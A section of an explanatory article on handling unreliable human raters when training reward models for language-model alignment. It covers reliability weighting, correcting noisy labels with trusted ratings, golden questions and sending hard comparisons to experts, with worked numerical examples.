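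### Trusting some labels more than others

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between raters to decide how much each comparison should influence training. They first estimate each rater's error rates and the most probable true answer to each comparison, using Dawid and Skene's method with ties as a third answer. A rater's reliability is their estimated accuracy, averaged over the three possible true answers.

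The votes for each response, weighted by reliability, then give a consistency score, s, which is 1 if the raters are unanimous and 0 if they are evenly split. The DPO loss for that comparison is multiplied by

weight = ½ · ( 1 + tanh(s / λ) )

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods, though the weighting is milder than it may appear. Since s is never negative, the weight always lies between one half and one. A comparison that divides five equally reliable raters by three to two therefore still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

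This approach needs several labels per comparison, and it favors raters who agree with each other, whether or not they are right. Reliability weights also can't restore the size of a reward gap. If only the inattentive rater compares C with B, C wins 62% of the time. Giving all those labels less weight leaves the 62% unchanged, so the inferred gap is still 0.5 points instead of 2.

Changing the model of the rater can help more. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well each judgement is likely to reflect the rater's true preferences, given what the rater knows. In a setting where raters were likely to make mistakes, this made the learned preferences depend more on the factual accuracy of responses.

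A developer can also correct labels using a small set of trusted ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for ratings of single responses as good or bad. Let m be the chance that a rater marks a good response as bad, and f the chance that a rater marks a bad one as good. Then

true share of good = (observed share − f) / (1 − m − f)

If m is 20%, f is 10% and raters call 59% of a given kind of response good, the true share is 70%. The method requires m + f to be less than 1. If m + f equals 1, a rating carries no information about whether the response is good, just as a comparison by a rater with β = 0 carries no information about which response is better.

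The error rates generally can't be determined from the noisy ratings alone, so CleanRM uses trusted ratings for 5% of the training data. One network predicts the error rates, m and f, for every response. It is trained so that the joint distribution of response content and corrected ratings matches that of response content and trusted ratings. The reward model then trains on a loss that is unbiased if the predicted error rates are correct.

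On HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, ordinary training on corrupted ratings predicted the true ratings worse than always guessing the average (an R² of −0.19). CleanRM reached an R² of 0.34, and the best of 20 competing methods reached 0.29. A version with one error rate for all responses reached only 0.10, which suggests that letting the error rate vary across responses was important. But the researchers simulated the errors to vary in this way, and the test involved no raters of different skill.

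CleanRM could still help correct for differences in annotator skill when the subject determines who judges. If specialists rate science and less careful people rate poetry, the network can learn low error rates for science and high ones for poetry without data on who rated what. It would need trusted ratings in both subjects. It would work less well if experts and novices rated the same kind of response, since the network would learn their average error rate.

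### Better collection and what it costs

Many of these corrections depend on information that is easy to save during collection and often impossible to recover afterwards. The easiest to save is a stable code for each rater, which needn't reveal a name. Jha recommends keeping every individual label as well as the combined one. The software should also record the probability that each comparison would be assigned to each group of raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that records of workload, breaks and the material a rater saw earlier are usually unavailable too. Saving these would help distinguish raters with poor judgment from raters who were tired.

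Having raters share some comparisons slightly reduces how many different comparisons a project covers. With 100 raters producing 100 labels each, a project could cover 10,000 different comparisons. If ten of each person's labels go to a common set of 200 comparisons, five people will judge each comparison in that set, and the total falls to 9,200. The analyst can then estimate how sensitive raters are relative to one another, but only roughly, because each person has just ten shared labels.

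Comparisons with known answers, called golden questions, can detect errors that raters share. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have very certain answers and look like ordinary work. In experiments on a crowdwork site, their questions revealed raters' behaviour better than standard attention checks, which tell people to give a particular answer.

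The β formula shows why it helps to use screening questions with clear answers. When one response is two points better, the attentive rater (β = 1) is right 88% of the time and the inattentive one (β = 0.25) 62%. A pass mark of 16 out of 20 would admit 92% of attentive raters and 8% of inattentive ones. When the difference is eight points, the attentive rater is almost always right and the inattentive one is right 88% of the time. Requiring a perfect score would then admit 99% of attentive raters and still only 8% of inattentive ones. Easy questions test care well, but they don't test whether a rater would notice a subtle drug interaction.

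Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest paying a bonus to raters who pass a test made of golden questions. They prove that the loss from imperfect monitoring then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of golden questions, so halving the loss takes nearly four times as many questions. This is expensive for large pools of occasional raters. Twenty golden questions for each of HelpSteer3's 6,400 raters would mean 128,000 extra labels, while the dataset itself needed between 120,000 and 200,000. Testing regular raters thoroughly and giving the rest a few questions each would cost less.

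*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that the relationship between annotation quality and performance on later tasks is unclear, so it is hard to say how much a project should spend on such checks. Giving raters better tools is another way to improve the labels. HelpSteer3 encouraged web searches and banned language models, whereas *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its annotators external tools and help from advanced language models. Tools should reduce the gap between experts and novices, but raters who rely on the same model may copy its mistakes.

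### Why experts should still judge the hard comparisons

Random assignment prevents rater skill from confounding the labels, but it sends difficult questions to people who can't answer them. If one response is a point better than another, about ten labels from raters with β = 1 give a 95% chance that the majority prefers the better response. With raters at β = 0.25, it takes about 170 labels. An expert could therefore charge up to 17 times as much per label and still be worth hiring. If the less skilled raters share a misconception, collecting more of their labels won't correct it.

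Suitable experts can be hard to find. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, needed people with college-level knowledge of 30 subjects and describes finding them as a key challenge. Using experts on easy comparisons would be wasteful. Expertise also matters less for questions of taste, where experts may want something different from other users.

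A sensible compromise is to send most hard comparisons to experts and a small random share to general raters, and to have experts judge a few ordinary comparisons as well. If experts judge 90% of the hard ones, weighting the labels to imitate an even split would mean counting each general rater's label five times and each expert's about 0.56 times, giving the most weight to labels from the people least able to judge. It would be better to estimate each group's β from the overlap and some golden questions, and to use those values when training the reward model.
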